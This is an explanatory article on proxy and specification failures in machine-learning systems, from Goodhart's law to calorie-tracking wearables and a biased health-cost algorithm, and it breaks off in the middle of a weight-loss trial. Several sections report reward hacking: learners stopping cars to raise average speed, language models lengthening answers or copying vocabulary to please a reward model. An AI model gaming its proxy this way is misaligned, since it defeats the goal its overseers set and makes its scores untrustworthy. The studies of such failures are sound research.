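# Proxy and specification failures in machine-learning systems that include people

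## What are proxies and participants in a machine-learning system?

A machine-learning system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules a programmer wrote for each case. Its makers choose a quantity that a computer can record, such as clicks, steps, test scores or loan repayments, and a training procedure adjusts the program to make that quantity as high or as low as it can. The makers usually want something else, such as satisfied readers or healthier users. Improving the recorded quantity often improves what they want as well. Proxy and specification failures are the cases in which it doesn't, and when people use the system, supply its data or live with its decisions, they are often the reason for these failures.

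The goal of a machine-learning system is what its makers or users want. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. The specification is everything the designers set about the task: the proxy, the data, the actions the system may take and the time period that counts. A participant is a person whose behaviour affects the system and is affected by it. Participants include users, job applicants whom a model scores, raters who grade its answers, operators who run it and people who produce content for it to rank. A pedestrian who appears once in a training photograph is not a participant, because the model does not affect the pedestrian's behaviour.

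In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish three specifications using the example of a robot that carries a mug. The ideal specification is the designer's full wish, that the mug arrives promptly and nothing breaks. The design specification is the formula the designer writes down, which penalizes slowness and putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is what the robot then does. Rudner and Toner argue that the usual training methods force designers to write down a simplified proxy, and that a good proxy gets harder to find as the task gets more complex.

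Designers use proxies when they can't measure the goal itself. Sometimes the information isn't available in time. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives the example of academic journals, whose editors would like to know whether a finding will replicate before they accept it. Cost is another obstacle, since it limits how many questions a standardised test can include. Both problems apply to health. For example, a score calculated tonight can't include a heart attack that the user avoids in twenty years.

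### How models learn

A supervised model predicts a label from a set of inputs. To build one, developers collect examples with known labels. An example might pair the time of day and recent steps with the calories burned in the next hour. The developers choose a measure of error, often the squared difference between prediction and label, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) until the average error over the examples is small. The developers then test the model on examples that were not used to fit it. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) spells out the method's assumption that inputs and labels come from one fixed distribution, which attempts to predict the labels do not change.

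At each step, a reinforcement learner receives a description of the situation (the state), chooses an action and receives a number (the reward). *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a video app, where the state is what a user has watched and skipped, the action is the next video, and the reward is watch time. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, commonly r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about a third of its weight. The learner mostly repeats actions that have earned reward and sometimes tries others, so it can learn to keep a viewer watching without being told how.

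Developers retrain a model, or fit it again on newer data, because habits, prices and seasons change and make the old model less accurate. But a firm that retrains its model every month is fitting it partly to data from people who were exposed to the previous version that month. Gilbert and colleagues point out that this can give a supervised model the kinds of feedback they describe in reinforcement learning.

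### A coaching app

Users of an imaginary coaching app wear a wrist device that estimates calories burned from the movement and pulse it records. The app uses reinforcement learning to choose, several times a day, whether to send a prompt and which one to send, such as "take the stairs" or "walk briskly for twenty minutes before dinner." Its reward is the device's estimate of calories burned over the rest of the day, provided heart rate during exercise stays within a set range, say 100 to 140 beats a minute.

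The goal is to improve users' health. The proxy is estimated calories, but the estimate may differ from the energy a user spends, and spending more energy may not make that user healthier. The heart-rate range limits how the app may raise estimated calories. This range is also a stand-in, for safe and useful effort, and it depends on the same wrist device. The rest of the specification consists of the list of prompts, the readings the app receives, and the choice of a day as the measurement period.

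HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people with mildly raised blood pressure to move more. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes a version in which people wore a Fitbit tracker and could receive an activity suggestion at any of five times a day that they had chosen. *Did we personalize?* (2023), which examines a trial with 91 users, gives the learner's reward as the logarithm of the steps a person took in the thirty minutes after each decision. Because of the logarithm, a rise from 100 to 200 steps adds as much to the reward as a rise from 1,000 to 2,000. And because the reward counts only those thirty minutes, someone who takes their evening walk early, during that window, earns the same reward as someone who takes an extra walk.

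The wearer is the obvious participant in the imaginary app, but several other people can respond to it.

| Participant | What reaches them | How their reaction gets back to the app |
|---|---|---|
| User | Prompts and a daily calorie total | Exercises, ignores prompts, wears the device differently or takes it off |
| Family and friends | A companion who leaves the table to walk | Join in or object, which changes what the user does next time |
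| Prompt writers | Reports on which messages raised calories | Write more messages of that kind |
| Staff who run the app | A dashboard of calories per user | Adjust the heart-rate range, the reward or the number of prompts, and decide when to retrain |
| Device maker's engineers | Complaints and requests from app users | Change the formula that turns wrist signals into calories |
| Employer or insurer who pays for activity | Calorie totals for staff or customers | Attaches money to the number, which gives users a new reason to raise it |

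People can also respond to a system by ignoring it. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) notes that HeartSteps cannot experiment freely on its users, because people who receive too many messages get used to them and disengage.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

The difficulty is older than machine learning, and its best-known statement comes from monetary policy. Central banks in the early 1970s wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so many began to target the quantity of money. That quantity can be defined in several ways, and each country tended to choose the definition that had tracked national income, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The economist Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, recalls the episode in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a central-banking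 blog. The oil shock and the property bust would have disturbed most statistical relationships in those years, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures that central banks had made their targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he stated this as a law, that a statistical pattern seen in past data tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

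Goodhart himself described this as a throwaway line based on limited observation. Luck may explain part of the pattern, since the measure that looks steadiest in a short record probably ranks first partly by chance and will tend to look less steady afterwards. Goodhart also points out, though popular versions omit it, that authorities that set a target want to report success, so they may change their own conduct or ignore it when the people they regulate manipulate the figure. The coaching app's staff are in the same position with their dashboard.

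Most people know Goodhart's law in a shorter wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. She used it in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the spread of audit in British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in a glossary of open scholarship, records that the remark concerned examination performance. Strathern's version is easier to repeat than Goodhart's but less precise, because it treats a measure as either good or not, while Goodhart described a relationship between two quantities that can weaken by degrees. The term Goodhart failure keeps the idea of a relationship and means a case in which pursuing a proxy weakens or reverses its link with the goal.

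Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, reached a similar conclusion in the same decade. Campbell's law holds that the more a social indicator is used in public decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. Campbell's addition is the distortion of the activity itself. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on gains in pupils' test scores taught the answers to particular test items, so the scores stopped measuring what pupils knew. Reliance on police clearance rates, the share of crimes solved, distorted sentencing as well as the statistics. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, because each confession improved the department's figures, and some burglars probably confessed to crimes they had not committed.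 Campbell took such cases seriously but conceded that the evidence was mostly anecdotal.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas supplied the reasoning that Goodhart's remark lacked. Economists at the time estimated the coefficients of large forecasting models from past data, then used the models to simulate new policies. Lucas objected that those coefficients summarise people's decisions, which depend partly on what they expect to happen. A new policy gives people reason to expect something different, so it changes the coefficients that the simulations assume are fixed.

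His treatment of inflation shows the steps. A supplier sees the price of its own product but cannot tell at once whether all prices are rising or only that one. When prices in general rise faster than suppliers expected, they mistake part of the rise for stronger demand and produce more. Output above trend therefore equals b × (actual inflation − expected inflation), where b measures how strongly suppliers react. Suppose b is 0.5 and suppliers expect inflation of 2%. Output will be 1% above trend in years with 4% inflation, and a statistician will find a dependable link between inflation and output. But if a government tries to exploit the link by holding inflation at 4%, suppliers come to expect 4%, the gap between actual and expected inflation closes, and output returns to trend.

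The Lucas critique is broader than Campbell's worry about corruption because it applies even when nobody cheats. The suppliers in this example just plan sensibly with the information they have. A model can forecast the next quarter well and still be useless for judging a policy that nobody has tried. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) connects this to machine learning, where the new policy is the model itself. The coaching app's designers may predict last year's users very accurately, but those users had no coaching app. Lucas still saw some hope of working out how people will respond to a policy when it is a clear rule that they understand.

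### Ordinary error and three other sources of failure

A model that is merely inaccurate fails at its own task. If the coaching app predicts that a prompt will lead a user to burn 200 calories and the device records 120, the developers can see the error, and more data or a better model may reduce it. A problem that would remain even if the model predicted the proxy perfectly is a proxy failure. Better prediction won't fix it and may make it worse by letting the system pursue the wrong quantity more effectively. Errors in the wrist device cause proxy failures, because a model could predict the device's readings perfectly and still favour the wrong exercise if those readings were wrong.

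Some proxies are poor stand-ins from the start. Rudner and Toner cite an Amazon tool for rating job applicants' résumés that learned from the résumés of people the company had already hired. The company wanted strong candidates, but the tool favoured those who resembled earlier hires and marked down résumés that contained the word "women's". The tool had accurately copied the pattern in its data, and no applicant had to react for this to happen. In the coaching app, a calorie total leaves out sleep, strength and diet however well the device works. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish at least four mechanisms by which pursuing a metric can go wrong, and most of them need no reaction from anyone.

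Other proxies work until people change their behavior in response to the model. A coaching app is meant to change behavior, so a response is a fault only if the calorie total rises without a matching improvement in health. A user can raise the total by taking up running, or by waving their arms vigorously on the sofa after discovering that the device counts this as exercise.

People can also change without trying to influence the number. In an example from *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, a model's prediction of lower risk leads a bank to offer cheaper loans, which some borrowers who had looked risky can then repay. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that change what they predict, warns against treating that field as Goodhart's law under a new name. The lending example supports this warning because the borrower never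 tried to influence the score.

Retraining adds a further source of failure, because the model then learns from people it has changed. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes how a deployed model influences the surroundings that produce the data for its next version. Suppose 100 people use the coaching app. A prompt leads 60 of them to burn an extra 50 calories and has no effect on the other 40, who find it annoying. The average effect is 30 calories. The annoyed users take off their devices, so the next round of training has data only from the remaining 60, for whom the average effect is 50 calories. Prompts now look two-thirds more effective, and the retrained app sends more of them, although no user's response has improved.

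## Why can a precise proxy miss the goal before anyone reacts?

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of Goodhart failure, and only the adversarial kind needs another person's response. In a regressional failure, the options with the highest scores tend to be those whose scores were raised most by error. In an extremal failure, a system pushes the proxy outside the range in which people observed its link with the goal. In a causal failure, the system's action raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, or changes the relationship between the two. In an adversarial failure, someone with different aims learns which proxy is in use and exploits it, as a job applicant might by tailoring a résumé to a scoring model.

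*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online reply to an early version of this classification, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and that Goodhart's law was not originally about regressional error. The historical point is fair, but regressional error also weakens the link between proxy and goal, and we can calculate by how much with simple arithmetic.

### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

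Suppose the coaching app's designers compare 10,000 exercise plans. Each plan has a true health benefit G, which they cannot see, and a calorie-based score M, which equals the benefit plus an error. Benefits average zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. The errors have the same average and spread and are independent of the benefits, and both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. The best estimate of a plan's benefit is then

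E[G | M] = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)) = M / 2.

A plan that scores 40 probably owes about 20 points to its benefit and 20 to luck.

| Plans the designers keep | Average score | Average true benefit | Average benefit if they could rank by benefit itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 24.8 | 12.4 | 17.5 |
| Top 1% | 37.7 | 18.8 | 26.7 |
| Top 0.1% | 47.6 | 23.8 | 33.7 |

The top 1% of plans by score produce half the benefit their scores predict, and about 71% of what a perfect ranking would have produced. Stricter selection still helps, because the average benefit rises with each row. But the score predicts benefit much less well among the plans that remain, with a correlation of only about 0.30 within the top 1%, compared with 0.71 across all 10,000 plans.

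*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, suggests that this is the easiest kind of Goodhart failure to beat, using Bayes' rule. Here that means halving every score. This corrects the forecast but doesn't change the ranking, so the designers would still choose the same plans. The ranking changes only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, a plan that the designers tried on five users should have its score cut by a larger fraction than one they tried on 500.

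### When very large errors are common

Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) keeps the same sum of goal and error but changes how often large errors occur. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution.

Two plans illustrate the effect, a good one with a benefit of 1 and a useless one with a benefit of 0. To reach a score of 4, the good plan needs an error of at least 3 and the useless plan an error of at least 4. The table shows how many times more likely the good plan is than the useless one to reach each cut-off under three kinds of error.

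| Cut-off score | Normal error (standard deviation 1) | Exponential error (mean 1) | Power-law error (chance of exceeding x shrinks as x^−2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 43 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 291 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

With normal errors, raising the cut-off increases the good plan's advantage. With exponential errors, raising it makes no difference. With power-law errors, the good plan gradually loses its advantage as the cut-off rises, because almost everything that passes a high cut-off does so through a huge error.

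El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove the general versions. If goal and error are both normal, the correlation between score and goal among top-scoring options goes to zero extremely slowly. If the goal has an upper limit and the error is exponential, the average goal rises to a plateau, and optimising harder no longer improves it. They call this weak Goodhart. If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, the average goal rises, then drops sharply to the level a random choice would give. In this strong form, the correlation among top scorers turns negative for a while, because a poor option that passes a high cut-off tends to pass it by a wider margin than a good one does.

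A proxy stays safe under hard optimisation when its error has a thinner tail than the goal. If outstanding options are more common than wildly mistaken scores, a very high score is good evidence of an outstanding option. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when goal and error both follow power laws and the error's tail is thinner, the correlation between proxy and goal among top scorers approaches one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example of a proxy that is inaccurate but harmless, a score that is wrong by the same amount for every option and so still ranks them all correctly.

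For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal across all options. This minimum is roughly the top half for a correlation of 0.9, the top 14% for 0.99, and the top 1% for 0.99995. The rule is a rough guide for bad cases, since stricter selection kept helping with the exercise plans above even though their correlation was only 0.71.

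These theorems assume that the error is independent of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that without this assumption, the average goal can fall without limit if scores are most erratic for the worst options, because optimisation then selects those options. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal account that does not require independence.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose user drifts towards whatever it has already shown. They chose among 100,000 candidate recommenders using a test that underestimated this drift, though its scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. The candidate with the highest test score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the best candidate had a true score of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not offer this toy model as compelling evidence about real platforms, but it shows that a proxy with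 a correlation of 0.8 can still select a candidate that does badly on the true goal.

### Unfamiliar ranges and wrong routes

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal failures into two types. In one, the designers' model is too simple, but its errors are small in the range they observed. Suppose the coaching app's data come from people who exercise for up to an hour a day, and a straight line describes their health gains well. The same line predicts that five hours a day brings five times the gains of one hour.

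In the other type, the designers have the right relationship for the range they observed, but a different one holds beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that predicts damage well until the wind exceeds what it was designed for, after which it reads too low and predicts damage badly. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and argues that extremal failure is harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp.

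Causal failures come from intervening. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three points at which an intervention can break the link:

- **A shared cause of proxy and goal.** Pupils who are good at taking tests do well on two different exams. If a teacher drills test-taking skills until all the pupils have them, a score on one exam says less about the other.
- **A step between goal and proxy.** In the coaching app, exercise raises the pulse, and the pulse raises the calorie estimate. A prompt to drink strong coffee could raise the pulse and the estimate without any exercise. Trials of drugs that change heart rate have tested a similar assumption in patients.
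- **The proxy itself.** If the device maker changes its formula so that every estimate rises by 10%, the app's calorie totals improve overnight and nobody is healthier.

A causal failure can happen without any mistake about how the world worked beforehand. A company may understand local wind speeds perfectly and then build windmills that slow the wind.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a similar possibility in language models. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second model that learns to score answers. If informative answers tend to be longer and better, the reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality. Training against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

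### What the reward leaves out

A proxy may also do harm through what it omits, even if it measures everything else perfectly. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in a machine's reward. More of any attribute is better, but all of them draw on limited resources. The machine keeps changing the world to raise its reward. Resources left with an omitted attribute don't add to that reward, so the machine eventually moves them to the attributes the reward includes.

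Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designer values the sum of the four, but their squares can sum to at most 100, a limit that represents limited attention and screen space. The reward includes only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose the feed starts with 1 each for revenue and quality and 7 each for diversity and well-being, and that no attribute can go below zero. Its value to the designer is 16. As the machine shifts resources, the value rises to its maximum of 20, when each attribute is at 5. The reward is then 10 and can still grow, so the machine keeps shifting resources until revenue and quality are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. The reward and the value are now both 14.1, which leaves the value lower than it was at the start.

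Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a much stronger result. Under their assumptions, any fixed reward that omits at least one attribute eventually pushes the designer's utility below any given level. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, whereas the floor of zero limits the damage in the example above. Going far enough in any direction must also be either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns tend to produce this condition, because each extra unit of revenue is worth less and reduces other attributes by more. Finally, the machine must pursue its reward to the limit.

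How well this fits a real system depends mostly on whether the rewarded and omitted attributes compete for the same resources. A coaching app that fills a user's evenings with workouts will eventually cut into sleep. Before that point, exercise may well improve sleep, so the reward and the omitted attribute, sleep, rise together.

Two remedies follow from the same model. The first is to make the machine hold every omitted attribute at its present level, so that any gain in reward is a real gain. This is hard when nobody can list the omitted attributes. The second is to revise the reward at regular intervals. At each revision, the designer rewards the attributes that currently bring the most value for the resources they use, then steps in again before those priorities change. This guarantees improvement only if the machine changes the world slowly enough and wastes nothing. A machine that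 might destroy much diversity for a trivial gain in revenue is safe only if the designer switches it off at once. In the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state.

### Why the true reward rises before it falls

In the feed example, things got better before they got worse. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains this pattern geometrically, without relying on an omitted attribute. It describes each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, counting later visits for less. A policy's expected total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of these frequencies, and the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Training moves the policy through this solid, roughly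 in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

A walker in a walled field is a two-dimensional example. The proxy reward is how far east the walker gets, while the true reward is how far the walker gets in a direction 60 degrees north of east. At first, each metre east also gains half a metre in the true direction. The walker then reaches a wall that runs south-east and has to follow it to get any further east. Each metre along the wall gains 0.71 metres to the east but loses 0.26 metres in the true direction. If the angle between the two rewards had been only 30 degrees, each metre along the wall would have gained 0.26 metres in the true direction.

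A reversal is less likely when the angle between the proxy and the true reward is small. It becomes more likely with further optimisation, because the path keeps meeting new boundaries and bending further from its original direction.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy first raises and then lowers the true reward. They used small artificial worlds, including grids, branching trees and randomly generated problems with up to 512 states. For each world they drew a true reward at random, built proxies at increasing distances from it, and trained policies under increasing optimisation pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, out of 30,400 data points. That figure depends on their mix of worlds and rewards, so it doesn't estimate the rate in deployed systems, whose designers don't choose rewards at random. The drops were smaller when the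 learner gave less weight to future rewards.

They also derive a rule for when to stop training. The designer first sets an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy gained per unit of movement falls below sin θ times the rate for moving straight in the proxy's direction. For the walker, a bound of 60 degrees gives a threshold of 0.87. The rate along the wall is 0.71, so the walker stops there. With a bound of 30 degrees, the threshold is 0.5 and the walker continues.

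The rule prevented a drop in every experiment, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. This is because the rule stops as soon as any true reward within the bound could start to fall, even if most of them would keep rising. The guarantee no longer holds if the designer sets the bound too low.

If a proxy is within d points of the goal for every possible policy, the policy that maximises the proxy scores at most 2d points below the best policy on the goal. A proxy that is a good approximation everywhere is therefore nearly harmless. This bound doesn't cover the proxies that cause serious trouble, which are accurate in familiar conditions and badly wrong elsewhere. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, which may not be true, of a colonial reward for dead cobras in India that led people to breed them. The number of dead cobras was a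 reasonable measure of progress while people hunted wild ones, but it was no longer even roughly right once people bred cobras for the reward.

The theorem still holds whenever the bound on the angle is correct, but the bound is hard to find because the angle takes account of all states and actions, including those that ordinary policies hardly ever reach. Two rewards can agree on nearly every record the designers have and still have a large angle between them. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with expert judgement, but the experts would have to judge unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones.

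### Simulated traffic, epidemics and diabetes

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, of what happens when more capable models are trained on flawed proxies. They built nine proxies in four simulated settings and trained models of different sizes on each. As model size increased, true reward fell for five of the proxies. For four of those five, it fell suddenly, when the model switched to a different kind of behaviour.

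In the traffic simulation, a learner controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The true goal included short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller models merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Larger models stopped their cars on the slip road, which let the more numerous cars on the motorway keep moving fast. Average speed rose, but so did the average commute time, because some passengers never got onto the motorway. The simulated drivers followed a fixed formula throughout, so none of them adapted to the learner.

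The epidemic simulation used population data from Austin, Texas. The learner adjusted social-distancing rules to balance health and the economy, while the true reward also counted political damage. Larger models imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. But the rules were then strict when the public could see few signs of infection, which Pan and colleagues counted as politically damaging.

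The diabetes simulation is a less convincing case of failure. The learner gave insulin to a simulated patient, and its proxy was a medical measure of risk from abnormal blood glucose. Pan and colleagues took the true goal to be low cost for a patient with little money. Larger models lowered the risk but used more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit. Many doctors and patients would call the lower risk the goal and the cost a constraint.

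Three of the four proxies that replaced or left out a factor led to a decline as models grew, compared with one of the four that gave the right factors the wrong weights. With nine hand-built cases, this is only suggestive, but it fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's emphasis on omissions.

Most of the proxies also kept a strong positive correlation with the true reward, even in trained models whose true reward had fallen. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, proposes tracking the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window and treating a drift towards zero as a warning of failure. The method needs regular measurements of the true reward, and Pan and colleagues' results suggest that it could miss some failures. Their own detectors compared a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one, and each performed poorly on at least one task.

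Research since 2022 has increasingly focused on language models. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in these models. A high proxy reward correlates with real quality early in training, but superficial features dominate the score once the model produces unfamiliar kinds of output. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports one such case in prompt optimization. A new prompt raised a model's score from 23.1% to 80.0% on a measure of how well its stated reasons matched the expected ones. The model had adopted the right vocabulary but was no more precise at identifying defects.

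The same paper cites work from 2025 showing that, under different conditions, the true reward can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, instead of rising and then falling. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the designers specify the proxy in astronomical detail. If they limit the agent's capability enough, even a crude proxy can improve on the present state of affairs.

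### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

The best-documented case from a deployed system is commercial software that many US health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex needs extra help from nurses and more appointments. The software predicts who will need the most care. The case involves no reinforcement learning and no strategic behaviour by patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one widely used product with records from a large academic hospital. The sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015.

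The software predicted each patient's future health-care costs as a proxy for illness, since sicker patients generally cost more. But because access to care was unequal, the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, a later study of the same problem, notes that models predicted cost equally well for both groups. The proxy was precise, so a test of predictive accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

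The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than White patients' 3.8. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the line with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

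The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, which, according to Becker's Hospital Review, covered nearly 3.7 million patients and showed 48,772 more chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the label from cost alone to a combination of cost and health. Black patients had more chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk score, and the change reduced this excess by 84% according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*, or by 86% according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

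The number of recorded chronic conditions is itself a proxy. Patients who seldom see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so the audit may understate the gap. Laboratory results and vital signs offer a partial check. They also showed worse health among Black patients in the sample, who had higher average blood pressure and long-term blood sugar.

Designers may not need a full audit to spot a bad label. The later study compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as possible labels. A sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, was enough to identify which label produced the least bias. The researchers could make this comparison because they had health records as well as costs.

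## What happens when software steers people by calories, steps or heart rate?

A coaching app rarely has direct information about its users' health. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare a cost-based score with blood pressure and laboratory results, but a wrist device senses little more than movement and pulse. How well its calorie total indicates health depends first on how accurate the total is.

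### How a wrist device estimates calories

A typical device contains an accelerometer, which records movement, and a green light with a sensor beside it. Blood absorbs green light, so the amount reflected back changes with each heartbeat, and the device counts these changes to get the pulse. Software combines movement and pulse with the age, sex, height and weight the user entered. It estimates the calories burned through activity and adds them to what a body of that size would burn at rest.

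Pulse is informative because the heart beats faster to supply working muscles with oxygen, and the body burns about 5 calories (kilocalories) for each litre of oxygen it uses. Manufacturers rarely publish their formulas, but Keytel and colleagues (2005), in *Prediction of energy expenditure from heart rate monitoring during submaximal exercise*, give one for men:

calories per minute = (−55.1 + 0.631 × pulse + 0.199 × weight in kg + 0.202 × age) / 4.18

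This formula estimates that a 40-year-old man who weighs 80 kg burns 320 calories in half an hour of exercise at 120 beats a minute. If a hot room raises his pulse to 130 during the same exercise, the estimate rises to about 365. Beta-blockers, a common type of heart medicine, slow the pulse and would lower the estimate.

To test a device, researchers compare it with a mask that measures the oxygen a person breathes in and the carbon dioxide they breathe out. *Accuracy in Wrist-Worn, Sensor-Based Measurements of Heart Rate and Energy Expenditure in a Diverse Cohort* (Shcherbina et al., 2017) tested seven devices on 60 volunteers who walked, ran and cycled. Six of the seven measured heart rate with a median error below 5%. The median error for calories was 27% on the best device and 93% on the worst. *Apple Watch accuracy in monitoring health metrics* (Choe and Kang, 2025) pooled 56 studies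 and found average errors of about 4% for heart rate, 8% for steps and 28% for calories.

An error of 28% would matter less if it were the same for every activity, because the app could still identify which prompts work best. But the wrist barely moves when someone pushes a pram or pedals a bicycle, and it moves a lot when they wash dishes. *Personalized HeartSteps* lists incidental hand movements as one reason wristband step counts are noisy. Suppose a brisk walk burns 150 calories and the device records 190, while a session with weights burns 180 and the device records 130. An app that learns from these readings will recommend the walk, even though the user would burn more calories with the weights.

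### A drug that lowered heart rate

Heart rate is the most accurate of these readings, so it allows a cleaner test of whether changing a reading changes health. *Heart rate modulation in stable coronary artery disease without clinical heart failure* (Perna, Vagnarelli and colleagues, 2016) describes a raised heart rate as a marker of risk in people with stable coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. The drug ivabradine slows the heart's natural pacemaker without changing blood pressure or the force of the heartbeat. If a fast pulse itself causes harm, the drug should prevent some heart attacks.

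The SIGNIFY trial tested whether lowering heart rate with the drug ivabradine helps people with stable coronary artery disease. In *Ivabradine in Stable Coronary Artery Disease without Clinical Heart Failure*, Fox, Ford and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 19,102 patients with a resting heart rate of at least 70 beats a minute to ivabradine or a placebo, on top of their usual treatment. Doctors adjusted the dose to bring heart rate down to between 55 and 60. The main outcome was death from cardiovascular causes or a non-fatal heart attack.

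The review *The Role of Ivabradine in the Management of Angina Pectoris* describes a study in which the drug ivabradine lowered heart rate as intended. After three months, heart rate averaged 60.7 beats a minute with ivabradine and 70.6 with placebo, and the gap lasted for the rest of the study. After a median of about 28 months, 6.8% of the ivabradine group and 6.4% of the placebo group had died of cardiovascular causes or had a heart attack. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of these events in the two groups, was 1.08 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.20), so lowering heart rate had no detectable benefit on this outcome.

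Among the 12,049 patients whose angina (chest pain from poor blood supply to the heart) limited their activity, the result was worse with ivabradine (7.6%) than with placebo (6.5%), although their symptoms improved. Perna and colleagues call the explanation uncertain. They found no sign that very low heart rates were to blame and suspected side effects such as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. *Expert Consensus on Ivabradine-based Therapy for Heart Rate Management* points to the patients' age and higher-than-usual doses.

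The apparent harm may also be chance. *A genetic model of ivabradine recapitulates results from randomized clinical trials* studied a genetic variant that slows the heart in a similar way to ivabradine, and its results support a neutral effect on heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths. In SHIFT, an earlier trial in patients with heart failure, ivabradine did reduce a combined measure of cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions for worsening heart failure, according to the same paper.

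SIGNIFY fits the definition of a causal Goodhart failure, in which an action changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. A trained runner has a low resting pulse because the heart pumps more blood with each beat, but a drug can lower the pulse without producing that kind of heart. The trial doesn't show that lowering the pulse through exercise is useless, but it does show that an app can't count a lower heart rate as better health without data on what lowered it.

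### Wearables and weight loss

The IDEA trial, reported in *Effect of Wearable Technology Combined With a Lifestyle Intervention on Long-term Weight Loss* (Jakicic, Davis and colleagues, 2016), tested whether a wearable device would help people who were already trying to lose weight. It enrolled 471 overweight or obese adults aged 18 to 35, who all began with a low-calorie diet, an exercise plan and group counselling. After six months, one group recorded their diet and activity on a website. The other group received a device, worn on the upper arm, that tracked their activity and gave them feedback on it.

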